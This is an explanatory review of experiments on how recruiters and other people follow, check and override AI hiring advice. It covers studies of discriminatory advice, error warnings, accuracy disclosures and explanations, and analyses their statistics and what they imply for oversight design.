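The study's data look like the middle column. The researchers plotted the gender or nationality bias in people's choices against the preferences they had stated beforehand. The lines for no advice, fair advice and discriminatory advice were parallel, so people's preferences affected their choices no more with advice than without it. If adherence had been selective, the line would have been steeper for the discriminatory system, because people who already preferred men would have moved further than the rest. This isn't conclusive, because selective adherence is hard to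 detect when people hardly follow advice.

The parallel lines are also evidence against a concern that Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist Khan, that a fair system could help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a biased employer hires the man unless the woman is at least two points better. Without the system, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. An accurate and fair system reports 7 and 6, so the man gets the job. If the system had this effect, preferences should have mattered more among professionals who had the fair system, but they did not.

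### The Commission's different summaries

The European Commission has described these findings in ways that are hard to reconcile at first. *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their discriminatory preferences. The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely" to follow a system whether or not it was fair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, the abstract for a 2024 conference talk by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases.

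All three rest on the same low rate of adherence. "Just as likely" compares the two systems and doesn't indicate how often people followed either. With two applicants, 55% is close to chance, and in the full report it applies to the strongest recommendations. "Largely ignored" is therefore a fair description of individual choices, but it is misleading about the outcome, because the advice changed which gender had the advantage. The added claim about discriminatory preferences needs care, since those preferences had as much influence on people who received no advice.

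### Why adherence was lower than in the résumé experiment

The most likely reason is that the professionals had other information to judge by. Wilson and colleagues had matched their résumés, but in the Commission's study the applicants visibly differed in education, income, age and interview score, and the professionals had just said which of these they cared about. On average, they gave more weight to high education and high income than the fair systems did. They therefore often had a reason to disagree with the recommendations, even if that reason was a poor predictor of who was good at arithmetic.

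Stating those preferences first may have added to the effect, because a person who has just told a researcher that education matters a great deal, and seen that answer in a table, may feel some pressure to choose consistently with it.

Checking was also easy because all the facts about both applicants fitted into one small table, whereas the résumé-screeners had five documents and four minutes. The advice also took a different form. A green check amounts to an instruction to interview someone, while "+" against "−" leaves the reader to decide how much the gap matters. Finally, comprehension questions screened out about a third of the people who started, so the rest were probably more attentive than average.

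The professionals' expertise is a less convincing explanation, because they chose no better than chance. The warning about discrimination can't explain much either, because people with the fair system followed its advice just as little. But the two experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

### What the professionals said about overriding

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each and brought them together in small online workshops. The 13 were volunteers, so their views may not be typical, but those views help to explain the low adherence. They liked using AI to process data, were less keen on using it to guide decisions, and trusted it least to judge "soft" qualities. Several of their doubts concerned the interview score. They believed they were better than a system at judging individual cases.

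The participants distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They are therefore an unreliable safeguard against a system that discriminates in a way that suits the employer, but they would probably take a clear instruction from the employer seriously.

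The recruiters and bank staff told the researchers that they needed more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the system. They also complained that they never learned whether they or the system had been right, so they could not discover that their own judgement was adding nothing.

The study did not test a remedy for either problem. Gaudeul and colleagues propose guidelines on when to override, a way for users to justify overrides, reviews of those overrides, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the authority that supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, also deals with human oversight. According to a law firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), it advises that operators should have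 a clear interface, all the information they need, and the authority to override without fear of repercussions. Applied to the payroll vacancy, these ideas might look like this:

| What the recruiter lacks | What the screen could show | What a written rule could say |
|---|---|---|
| A test for when to override | Which facts the system used, and which it never had | A certificate that the system missed is a valid reason; nationality or a shared hobby is not |
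| Permission to disagree | An override option as easy to use as the accept option | Overrides will not count against her |
| Feedback on results | How earlier hires turned out, including those she chose against the advice | Who reviews the results, and when |
| A view of her own habits | Her selection rates by group over many vacancies | What happens if a gap appears |

A list of the facts that the system used may be the most practical of these. The professionals said their strength was noticing things about an applicant that the system could not judge. They could not do so in the experiment, because they saw only the six facts that the discriminatory system used. A real recruiter has the whole résumé, and a rule could require her to name the fact in it that justifies an override.

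Requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it, and the discriminatory system caused harm through the advice that people accepted. An employer could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the system's advice.

The European Commission hoped the project would show whether people misuse AI advice deliberately, which would call for restrictions, or by mistake, which would call for help. The results suggest that both happen. When asked directly, before seeing any advice, only 17% of the professionals rated an applicant's gender as irrelevant, and only 10% rated nationality that way. Better feedback won't change the mind of someone who considers nationality a legitimate criterion, so the employer has to rule it out in writing and then check the selection rates.

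## Warnings, responsibility notices and summary scores on a recruitment dashboard

The simplest guidance an employer can give its recruiters is a few sentences to read before they start. *Check the box!* reports an experiment in which Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues at the University of Graz tested two such texts. One warned users that the system makes errors, and the other told them they were legally responsible for the decision. The warning led people to open more pages about the applicants, but neither text significantly improved their choices.

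The researchers also compared a single matching score with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Which format people saw made no significant difference to their choices either.

### A dashboard with errors to find

Of the 93 participants, 90% were full-time students, mostly of psychology. Their average age was 23, and only ten had any experience in human resources. In a university computer room, they imagined they were HR professionals filling two posts, first head of a marketing department and then branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they received a printed job description and had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants and rank them.

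The dashboard's opening page listed all ten applicants with the system's assessment and a few keywords from each CV. Clicking on an applicant opened an overview of that person's background, which led to pages comparing the applicant with the job requirements. Participants could also read a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about personality.

For each post, five of the ten applicants were better suited than the others. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The system overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

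In the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the system recommended only suitable candidates. In the Graz study, a participant who simply followed the system could choose an unqualified candidate, and could see the evidence against the system with one click.

### Three sets of instructions

All participants read an explanation of how the dashboard worked, and 28 read nothing more. Another 33 also read that AI had calculated each applicant's suitability, that similar systems had made errors in earlier studies, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.

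The remaining 32 participants read about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. According to the text, participants therefore had to check the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the selection. They also read that they would be asked about their reasoning afterwards, but the researchers never made them justify their choices.

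Both texts asked people to check, but gave different reasons. The table shows each group's averages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the basic instructions.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, first task | 27 | 36 | 24 |
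| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second task | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Clicks in transcripts, second task | 1.3 | 2.9* | 1.9 |
| Transcript pages opened, second task | 1.2 | 2.3* | 1.8 |
| Correct choices out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

### What the two texts changed

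In the first task, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the group with basic instructions. In the second task, the gap on those pages was almost as large but not significant. The significant differences were in the use of transcripts, on which the warned group spent 17 more seconds. The planted errors were not in the transcripts, so this extra effort could not have exposed them.

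There is evidence that the warning increased checking, but only on some measures. Kupfer and colleagues recorded time, clicks and pages at three depths of the dashboard in two tasks, which allows 18 comparisons between the warned group and the group with basic instructions. Four were significant, and three of these were for the same behaviour, reading transcripts in the second task.

The responsibility notice had no significant effect on any of these measures. Yet participants who saw it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR, averaging 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 among those given basic instructions. An employer that only asked its staff whether they check recommendations could get a similarly overoptimistic answer.

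This null result is surprising because responsibility had reduced automation bias in an earlier flight simulation. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice added little because people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated. They also cite research in which holding people accountable for how they decided improved their decisions, but holding them accountable for the outcome did not. The Graz notice combined both kinds of accountability, since participants read that they were responsible for the selection and would be asked about their reasoning.

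Another possibility is that an order to verify doesn't explain what could go wrong. *Check the box!* summarises a flight-simulator study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who were only prompted to.

Neither text had a significant effect on the number of correct choices in either task (p = 0.30 and p = 0.32), but the warned participants rated their own decisions more highly. This could be false confidence, which would be a worrying side effect of a warning. It could also be an artefact of the questionnaire, because two of its four items covered whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked. Participants who had opened more pages could truthfully rate themselves higher on these items without having chosen better applicants.

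The paper's abstract recommends warnings and less condensed data to "reduce automation bias and enhance decision quality". The results support the claim that warnings reduce automation bias, but they don't support the claim that either measure improves decision quality.

### What 93 participants can show

Kupfer and colleagues calculated that they needed 90 participants to detect medium-sized effects. But each comparison between two sets of instructions involves only about 30 people per group, so a true difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. On this task, that is a difference of a little over half a correct choice out of five.

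In the first task, the warned group made on average 0.29 more correct choices than the group with basic instructions. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about −0.1 to 0.7, so the warning might have helped or had no effect. In the second task, the difference was −0.07, with an interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.3.

The experiment offers some reason to think that checking helps. Participants who opened more detail pages chose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. But participants were not randomly assigned to open more pages, and those who did may also have been better at the task.

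If opening more pages accounted for the whole correlation, the extra pages that warned participants opened in the first task would have added about a quarter of a correct choice, by a rough calculation from the published figures. That is close to the 0.29 that the researchers observed, and both are far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The warning may therefore have a small benefit that only a much larger experiment could confirm.

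The task was also fairly easy. Random guessing would give 2.5 correct choices on average, and every group scored more than four, which left little room for improvement. A recruiter with 200 applications has less time for each one and more opportunities to miss an error.

### One score or three ratings

About half of the participants saw a percentage score for each applicant on the opening page. The others saw five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. Kupfer and colleagues expected the single score to encourage quick acceptance because averaging hides an applicant's individual strengths and weaknesses.

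Participants with the single score spent less time on the opening page (106 seconds instead of 181 in the first task, and 63 instead of 106 in the second). But they opened about as many of the deeper pages as those with separate ratings and chose about as well. They averaged 4.17 correct choices in the first task and 4.26 in the second, compared with 4.28 and 4.43 for those with separate ratings. Neither difference in correct choices was significant.

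The researchers conclude that employers should avoid highly condensed scores because such scores add nothing of value, but their data fit a more favourable interpretation equally well. Ten scores take less time to read than 30 ratings, and participants with the single score spent over a minute less on the opening page in the first task without making detectably worse choices. The system also produced the separate ratings. A rating of four for education doesn't show that the system has missed a Magister degree, so the reader still has to open the applicant's page.

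### Where participants looked

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) studied the order in which participants clicked through such a dashboard. It is almost certainly a second analysis of the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Several researchers worked on both papers, which match in their tasks, their dashboard, and the number, ages and degree subjects of their participants.

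The 93 participants completed 186 selections. In 31 of these, or one in six, the participant never opened any applicant's details. Thirteen people skipped the details in both tasks and five did so only in the first. All 31 of these selections contained at least one error.

The others gave more attention to applicants near the top of the list. Malin and colleagues counted which applicant each participant looked at most often. It was the top-ranked applicant for 36 participants in the first task and 20 in the second, whereas an even spread would have given each applicant about eight. They regard this as status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. Part of the effect may be that people start at the top and click around more on the first profile while they learn how the dashboard works.

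Participants who divided their attention more evenly among the applicants made better selections. They also tended to open more detail pages, which accounted for a little over a quarter of this association, while opening more transcripts accounted for none of it.

Malin and colleagues found that neither the error warning nor the responsibility notice changed this link between search and selection quality. Searching evenly was about as useful to people who had read a warning as to people who hadn't. A warning could still help by getting people to search more.

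One of the study's regressions associates the error warning with better selections, by about five percentage points, or roughly a quarter of an applicant in a selection of five. The association weakens and is no longer statistically significant once the regression includes the number of detail pages opened, which would be expected if warnings work by getting people to open those pages. But the analysis leaves out the 31 selections made without opening any details, and the warning may have influenced who skipped them. It also appears to treat each person's two selections as independent. The result therefore justifies little beyond running a larger trial.

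Malin and colleagues recommend that employers show applicants in random order or as an unranked set, give users feedback on how much checking they do, and switch the recommendations off from time to time. The experiment did not test any of these measures. A random order would spread the advantage of being listed first, but recruiters who stop reading early would then miss good applicants by chance.

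### Practising on a system that fails

Kupfer and colleagues suspect that experiencing errors would work better than a warning, as it did in the process-control experiments mentioned earlier, where operators supervised a simulated industrial system with an automated aid.

Experiencing an aid's mistakes during training may help people only with the kind of mistake they encountered. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants to work with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while the rest received only a warning that failures might occur.

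Participants who had experienced the misses monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they made about as many errors of commission as those who had only heard about failures. If recruiters learn in the same way, practice with overlooked applicants would teach them to search below the shortlist, but they would also need practice with overrated applicants to learn to question a high score.

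Such lessons can also wear off. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long participants worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had experienced. Failures affected participants more strongly than periods in which the aid worked properly, but a reliable system has many such periods and very few failures. *Check the box!* reports that participants in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gradually made fewer additional checks, though they kept making the necessary ones.

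More checking also won't help people who see the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway. This may be one reason *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is so pessimistic about training and instructions.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest repeating warnings regularly, programming deliberate errors into the software, and pointing them out when users miss them. An employer would have to use invented applicants for these errors, because altering a real person's score could stop that person from getting an interview.

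### Recruiters who knew how accurate their system was

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested whether a better system makes recruiters less careful. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website, at an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software job, solely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's actual mathematical ability.

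Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told those with a system how accurate it was. They assessed four applications alone and eight with their system, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

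His prediction came from a simple model. A recruiter can follow the system for free, or make an effort that costs her C and always leads to the right answer. If p is the probability that an applicant is suitable, given the system's advice, she makes the effort only when:

C < p < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.20. If the system is right 75% of the time, following it carries a 25% risk of error, which is above C, so she checks every applicant and makes no mistakes. If the system is right 85% of the time, the risk falls to 15%, so she stops checking and makes more mistakes than she did with the less accurate system, getting 15% of her decisions wrong.

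This depends on effort improving accuracy. Dell'Acqua assumes that effort leads to perfect accuracy, which keeps the mathematics simple, and notes that the tension would remain if effort only improved accuracy. But in his experiment, recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

| | No system | 75% system | 85% system | Nearly perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
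| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the system alone | – | 75% | 85% | over 99% |

Recruiters with the 75% system put in more effort, spending about ten seconds longer on each application than those without a system, a statistically significant difference. Those with the 85% system spent about as long as recruiters working alone, so it didn't measurably reduce their effort. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups.

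The claim that recruiters decided better with the weaker system is much less certain. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point (p = 0.52). A gap appears only on a ten-point scale that also rewards confidence in correct decisions, and that gap is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

Harvard's own summary, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, nevertheless describes the results as clear and striking. Recruiters with the weaker system had an advantage over recruiters working alone of 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, although the summary says they learned the system's weaknesses and improved.

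In the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out a larger loss. Recruiters with the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but their interventions brought this down to about 74%. By that measure they relied on the system too little, and Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one altogether.

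His argument is strong for the task Dell'Acqua set, because the applications contained only limited clues to mathematical ability. It is weaker for the errors in Graz, where anyone who opened the right page could see that an applicant had a Magister degree. Extra effort helps when the material contains evidence that the system has missed, but otherwise it mostly leads recruiters to replace the system's estimate with a less accurate one.

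### What to tell users about accuracy

Dell'Acqua's experiment can't show that the percentages changed anyone's behaviour because, as Collins notes, the descriptions also differed in tone. The 85% system was described as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", while the 75% system was described as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". Collins doubts that the numbers had any effect. The practice rounds are another possible cause, since the 85% system would make about one error in eight recommendations and the 75% system about two.

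Even if recruiters respond to an accuracy figure, it does little to help them decide which candidates to check. If 85% of the recommendations on a shortlist of 50 are right, seven or eight are wrong, and the figure doesn't show which. Recruiters also have nothing to compare the figure with unless they know how often their own judgments are right.

Knowing a system's accuracy doesn't stop people from overriding good advice. Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) knew that their system was 85% accurate. When the experiment made them more concerned about how they appeared to others, they followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. The answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. A responsibility notice could have the same effect if recruiters feel that agreeing with the software looks lazy.

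A more useful warning would describe where the errors occur. For the payroll vacancy, it could include a note that the software often misses certificates issued under an old name, and a request that the recruiter open the résumé of anyone marked as lacking one. The Graz warning was general, and Dell'Acqua's descriptions were no more detailed than a mention of "close calls", so neither experiment tested advice this specific.

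Software can also raise doubts about an individual recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a system that, when a user's trust is high, gives reasons its prediction might be wrong. The paper cites earlier studies in which such reasons reduced over-reliance more than supporting explanations did. Both approaches require the vendor to know how its system fails. Lowering the system's quality to keep recruiters alert would not require this knowledge, but it would give more applicants the wrong score.

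## Five experiments on explaining AI advice about applicants

Recruitment software can also show recruiters why it recommends an applicant, in the hope that they will spot bad recommendations by checking the reasons. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that tested two kinds of explanation with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Neither kind made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. Experiments on other tasks suggest that an explanation helps mainly when it makes a recommendation much quicker to check.

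### Sixteen résumés and a prescreening

Participants played a recruiter hiring a head of quality management for a car company. They received a list of selection criteria and judged 16 two-page résumés, one at a time, as suitable or unsuitable. Half of the applicants met the criteria, so every decision had a right answer. Everyone first practised on two résumés and learned whether they had judged them correctly.

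Some participants worked without advice. The others saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right for 12 of the 16 résumés (75%). The researchers chose at random which résumés came with wrong advice, so it did not fall mainly on the harder ones.

The first two experiments tested whether the source of the advice mattered. Some participants read that a new colleague had prescreened the applicants, and others that a program called AI-Hire had. The source made little difference. Experiment 1a used students, and Experiment 1b repeated it with people who worked in human resources. They had three years' experience on average, and about half worked in recruiting.

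In the last three experiments, all the advice came from AI-Hire, and some participants also saw an explanation. These experiments used only students, so the results on explanations don't come from working recruiters.

In Experiments 2a and 2b, the software highlighted words and phrases in the résumé, with darker shades for those that mattered more to its prediction. Participants had 60 seconds per résumé in Experiment 2a and as long as they liked in Experiment 2b.

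Experiment 2c used charts, because some participants had found the highlights overwhelming. Each selection criterion had a bar from 0 to 100%, which was green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red otherwise. An applicant was suitable only if every bar reached 100%. Cecil and colleagues expected the charts to make some errors obvious, such as a verdict of "unsuitable" when all the bars were green.

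The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The last two columns combine everyone who received advice, with or without an explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation tested | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 370 students | None | 68.2 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| 1b | 242 HR employees | None | 68.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| 2a | 328 students | Highlighted words | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
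| 2b | 143 students | Highlighted words, no time limit | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| 2c | 320 students | Charts | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

### What the explanations changed

In Experiment 2a, participants made 73.7% of their decisions correctly with unexplained advice and 74.4% with highlighted words. The figures were 72.8% and 73.6% in Experiment 2b, and 72.6% and 74.3% with the charts. None of these differences was significant.

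In Experiment 2a, the group that saw highlighted words with the advice and the group that got unexplained advice were only 0.7 percentage points apart. This is weak evidence that the explanation helped, even though only the group with highlighted words did significantly better than the group with no advice.

A small benefit is still possible, because all three differences favour the explained advice. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an average benefit of about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 3. The evidence that explanations helped people with wrong advice in particular is weaker. Participants with highlights caught slightly more of the system's errors in Experiment 2a and slightly fewer in Experiment 2b, and neither difference was significant. Time pressure therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the highlights failed.

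Cecil and colleagues also asked participants how useful and trustworthy the advice was, and combined the answers into one rating out of seven. Highlights had no significant effect on this rating in Experiment 2a. They raised it by half a point in Experiment 2b, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as participants' attitudes to AI.

More promisingly, the charts raised these ratings for right advice but not for wrong advice, as a good explanation should. But they also made participants about a third of a point more confident in their own decisions when the advice was wrong, and no more confident when it was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that people who spotted an error felt surer about overriding it. That may be true of some, but participants overall did not detect significantly more errors, so part of the extra confidence was probably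 misplaced.

People who followed wrong advice mostly seem not to have noticed that it was wrong. They rated it about as highly as other participants rated the correct advice they followed.

### When advice does more good than harm

In Experiment 2a, participants were right 70.6% of the time without advice. Correct advice raised this by 7.8 points, to 78.4%, and incorrect advice lowered it by 9.5 points, to 61.1%.

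Participants followed wrong advice 38.9% of the time. But people without advice made the wrong decision 29.4% of the time, so about three-quarters of the errors counted as over-reliance would probably have happened without the system. An employer that blamed the software every time someone followed wrong advice would considerably overstate its influence.

Each piece of wrong advice did slightly more harm than a piece of right advice did good. Right advice was three times as common, however, so the overall effect was positive:

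0.75 × 78.4 + 0.25 × 61.1 ≈ 74.1

This is about 3.5 points better than the 70.6% that participants achieved alone. The gain disappears at the level of system accuracy, p, that satisfies:

p × 78.4 + (1 − p) × 61.1 = 70.6

The solution is p = 9.5 / 17.3, or about 0.55. Participants would have done better without advice if the system had been right less than 55% of the time.

Cecil and colleagues do not calculate a break-even point. Calculating one from their averages assumes that people would follow right and wrong advice at the same rates however accurate the system was. In practice, people might follow a poor system less if they learned that it often made errors, and they might check a very good system less.

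The same calculation for the other experiments gives less favourable results.

| Experiment | Net gain when 75% of advice is right | Accuracy at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | +0.8 points | 70% |
| 1b | −0.7 points | 79% |
| 2a | +3.5 points | 55% |
| 2b | +0.6 points | 71% |
| 2c | +1.4 points | 65% |

The HR employees in Experiment 1b did slightly worse with advice than without it, because their break-even point was above the system's 75% accuracy. The break-even points are imprecise because the differences behind them are small, and only Experiment 2a found a significant overall difference between people with and without advice. They still show that a system that is right three times out of four may help its users very little.

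Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation, which is higher than the average of any advised group in the five experiments. Like the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, they did slightly worse than the system alone because they overrode some of its recommendations.

If the highlights in Experiment 2a had enabled people to do as well with wrong advice as with no advice, the overall score would have risen from 74.1% to 76.4%. Raising the system's accuracy from 75% to about 89% would have had the same effect, assuming reliance stayed constant. An explanation that led people to recognise every error would have raised the score to about 84%.

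### Making a recommendation cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of being right. This may be why so many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task from scratch, people have no new reason to check. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

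Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters' effort leads to the same conclusion. If an explanation cut the effort of checking from 0.20 to 0.10, a recruiter would start checking a system that is wrong 15% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The system was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the system was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

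The highlights reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Solving a maze that large takes a lot of searching, while following a coloured line and looking for a wall is fairly easy.

The researchers then gave another group the same routes as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which participants had to trace on the maze themselves. This group over-relied on the AI more than the group that saw highlighted routes, and about as much as the group that got no explanation. The highlights and the written directions contained the same information, so the amount of information can't explain the difference.

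In an exploratory study, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. The colour change practically marked the answer as wrong, which requires a system that can detect its own mistakes.

The highlighted words in Experiment 2a look like the highlighted routes but help less with checking the AI's advice. A route contains the whole argument for an exit, so one illegal step refutes it. A dark patch over "quality assurance" shows that the phrase influenced the prediction, but a recruiter still has to work out which criterion it relates to and whether the applicant meets it. She may have to read nearly as much of the résumé as before. Cecil and colleagues likewise suspect that the extra mental effort cancelled out the benefits.

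Highlights can also draw attention away from unmarked material. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes research in which tired users looked only at the parts of a text or image that the system had marked. Someone who read a résumé this way would be even less likely to find a qualification the system had missed.

The maze results may overstate what explanations can do in hiring. A maze has one correct exit, and the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible error. But a hiring system can give a consistent explanation for a wrong score. If it misreads a job title, for example, a chart may show the relevant criterion as fully met.

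### Whether recruiters with more at stake would check more

People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. In the fourth maze study, participants over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Most participants in the hiring experiments had little to lose from a bad choice.

Ziadeh and Knoche found a similar pattern when they compared studies of automation bias. Nine of the studies found it, and the four that did not had all recruited experts to do tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also used experts and realistic tasks, but their evidence for automation bias was much weaker. Many of the others paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

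Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive may explain much of the automation bias in earlier research. This is plausible, but they reviewed a small and mixed set of studies that were not specifically about hiring. They did not combine the results statistically, and their breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

Experiment 1b partly tests this idea. Its participants worked in human resources, where many of them do work similar to screening résumés, yet they followed right and wrong advice about as often as students did. But the vacancy was invented, and they would never have to work with the person they chose. If incentives matter as much as Ziadeh and Knoche suggest, we would not expect professional experience alone to keep people from following wrong advice. The break-even point of 79% may therefore be too pessimistic for recruiters who are accountable for their choices.

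### Explanations that reveal the use of gender

Explanations might also help by exposing discrimination. A recruiter who sees that the software gives weight to the word "husband" could discount its advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested whether such explanations make decisions fairer or merely lead to more overrides (*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2022).

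Six hundred members of the public read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Software that searches the web for potential applicants has to make similar judgements. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right. The six errors all followed a stereotype. The system labelled three female professors as teachers and three male schoolteachers as professors.

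Participants saw one of three versions:

- The first had no explanation.
- The second highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".
- The third highlighted words related to gender, including pronouns and "wife", but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering".

The two sets of highlights came from real models trained on separate vocabularies. The researchers picked biographies for which both models made the same recommendation, so that only the explanation would differ.

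Neither explanation significantly changed accuracy, which was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones. But gendered highlights led to more overrides than job-related ones. Gallaga puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. Participants who saw gendered words overrode right and wrong advice alike.

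These overrides nevertheless narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but 21.9% of the men professors. With gendered highlights, the gap fell from 19.3 points to 9.7, as participants demoted fewer women and more men. Their decisions became fairer by the standard of equal error rates, but participants became no better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

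That distinction matters outside the experiment because real systems probably make fewer mistakes. In the experiment, three of the six women the system labelled as teachers were really professors, so an indiscriminate override had an even chance of being right. A recruiter who overrode a more accurate system whenever she saw a gendered word would correct fewer errors and introduce more new ones.

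Job-related highlights had the opposite effect and widened the gaps between men and women. Participants also considered this system fairer, rating it 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the version that highlighted gendered words, even though the recommendations were identical. A vendor could make a biased system look fair by displaying only job-related reasons, and recruiters would probably override it less.

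Professionals in the European Commission's experiment did not react this way to a visibly discriminatory system, but they hardly followed any advice, so a drop in trust would have been hard to detect.

A different approach is to tell people directly how biased the system is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole to people with invented profiles. The participants made these decisions with no AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI system's racial bias and the information that contributed to it. The researchers generated the advice and the charts artificially.

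For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates. The average difference fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. The difference between male and female candidates fell from 24 points to 17 and 11. They conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that participants made eight decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, the average for these participants, would by chance alone show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The measured gaps are about the same size or smaller.

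Daish and colleagues anticipated this problem and report that they found no significant effect of the number of decisions in a simulation beforehand. But the experiment's results are so close to the pattern chance would produce that they are weak evidence for the chart. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

### Justifications and evidence

A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for every applicant on a shortlist. None of these experiments tested such paragraphs, so they don't show how often a persuasive but wrong one would mislead a recruiter. The closest comparison is the written directions for the mazes, which did not reduce over-reliance even though they described the route exactly.

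A paragraph about an applicant may be harder to check than those directions, because it can mix accurate facts with a mistaken one and the recruiter has to check each against the résumé. A language model can also write a plausible case for rejecting the same applicant, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the score.

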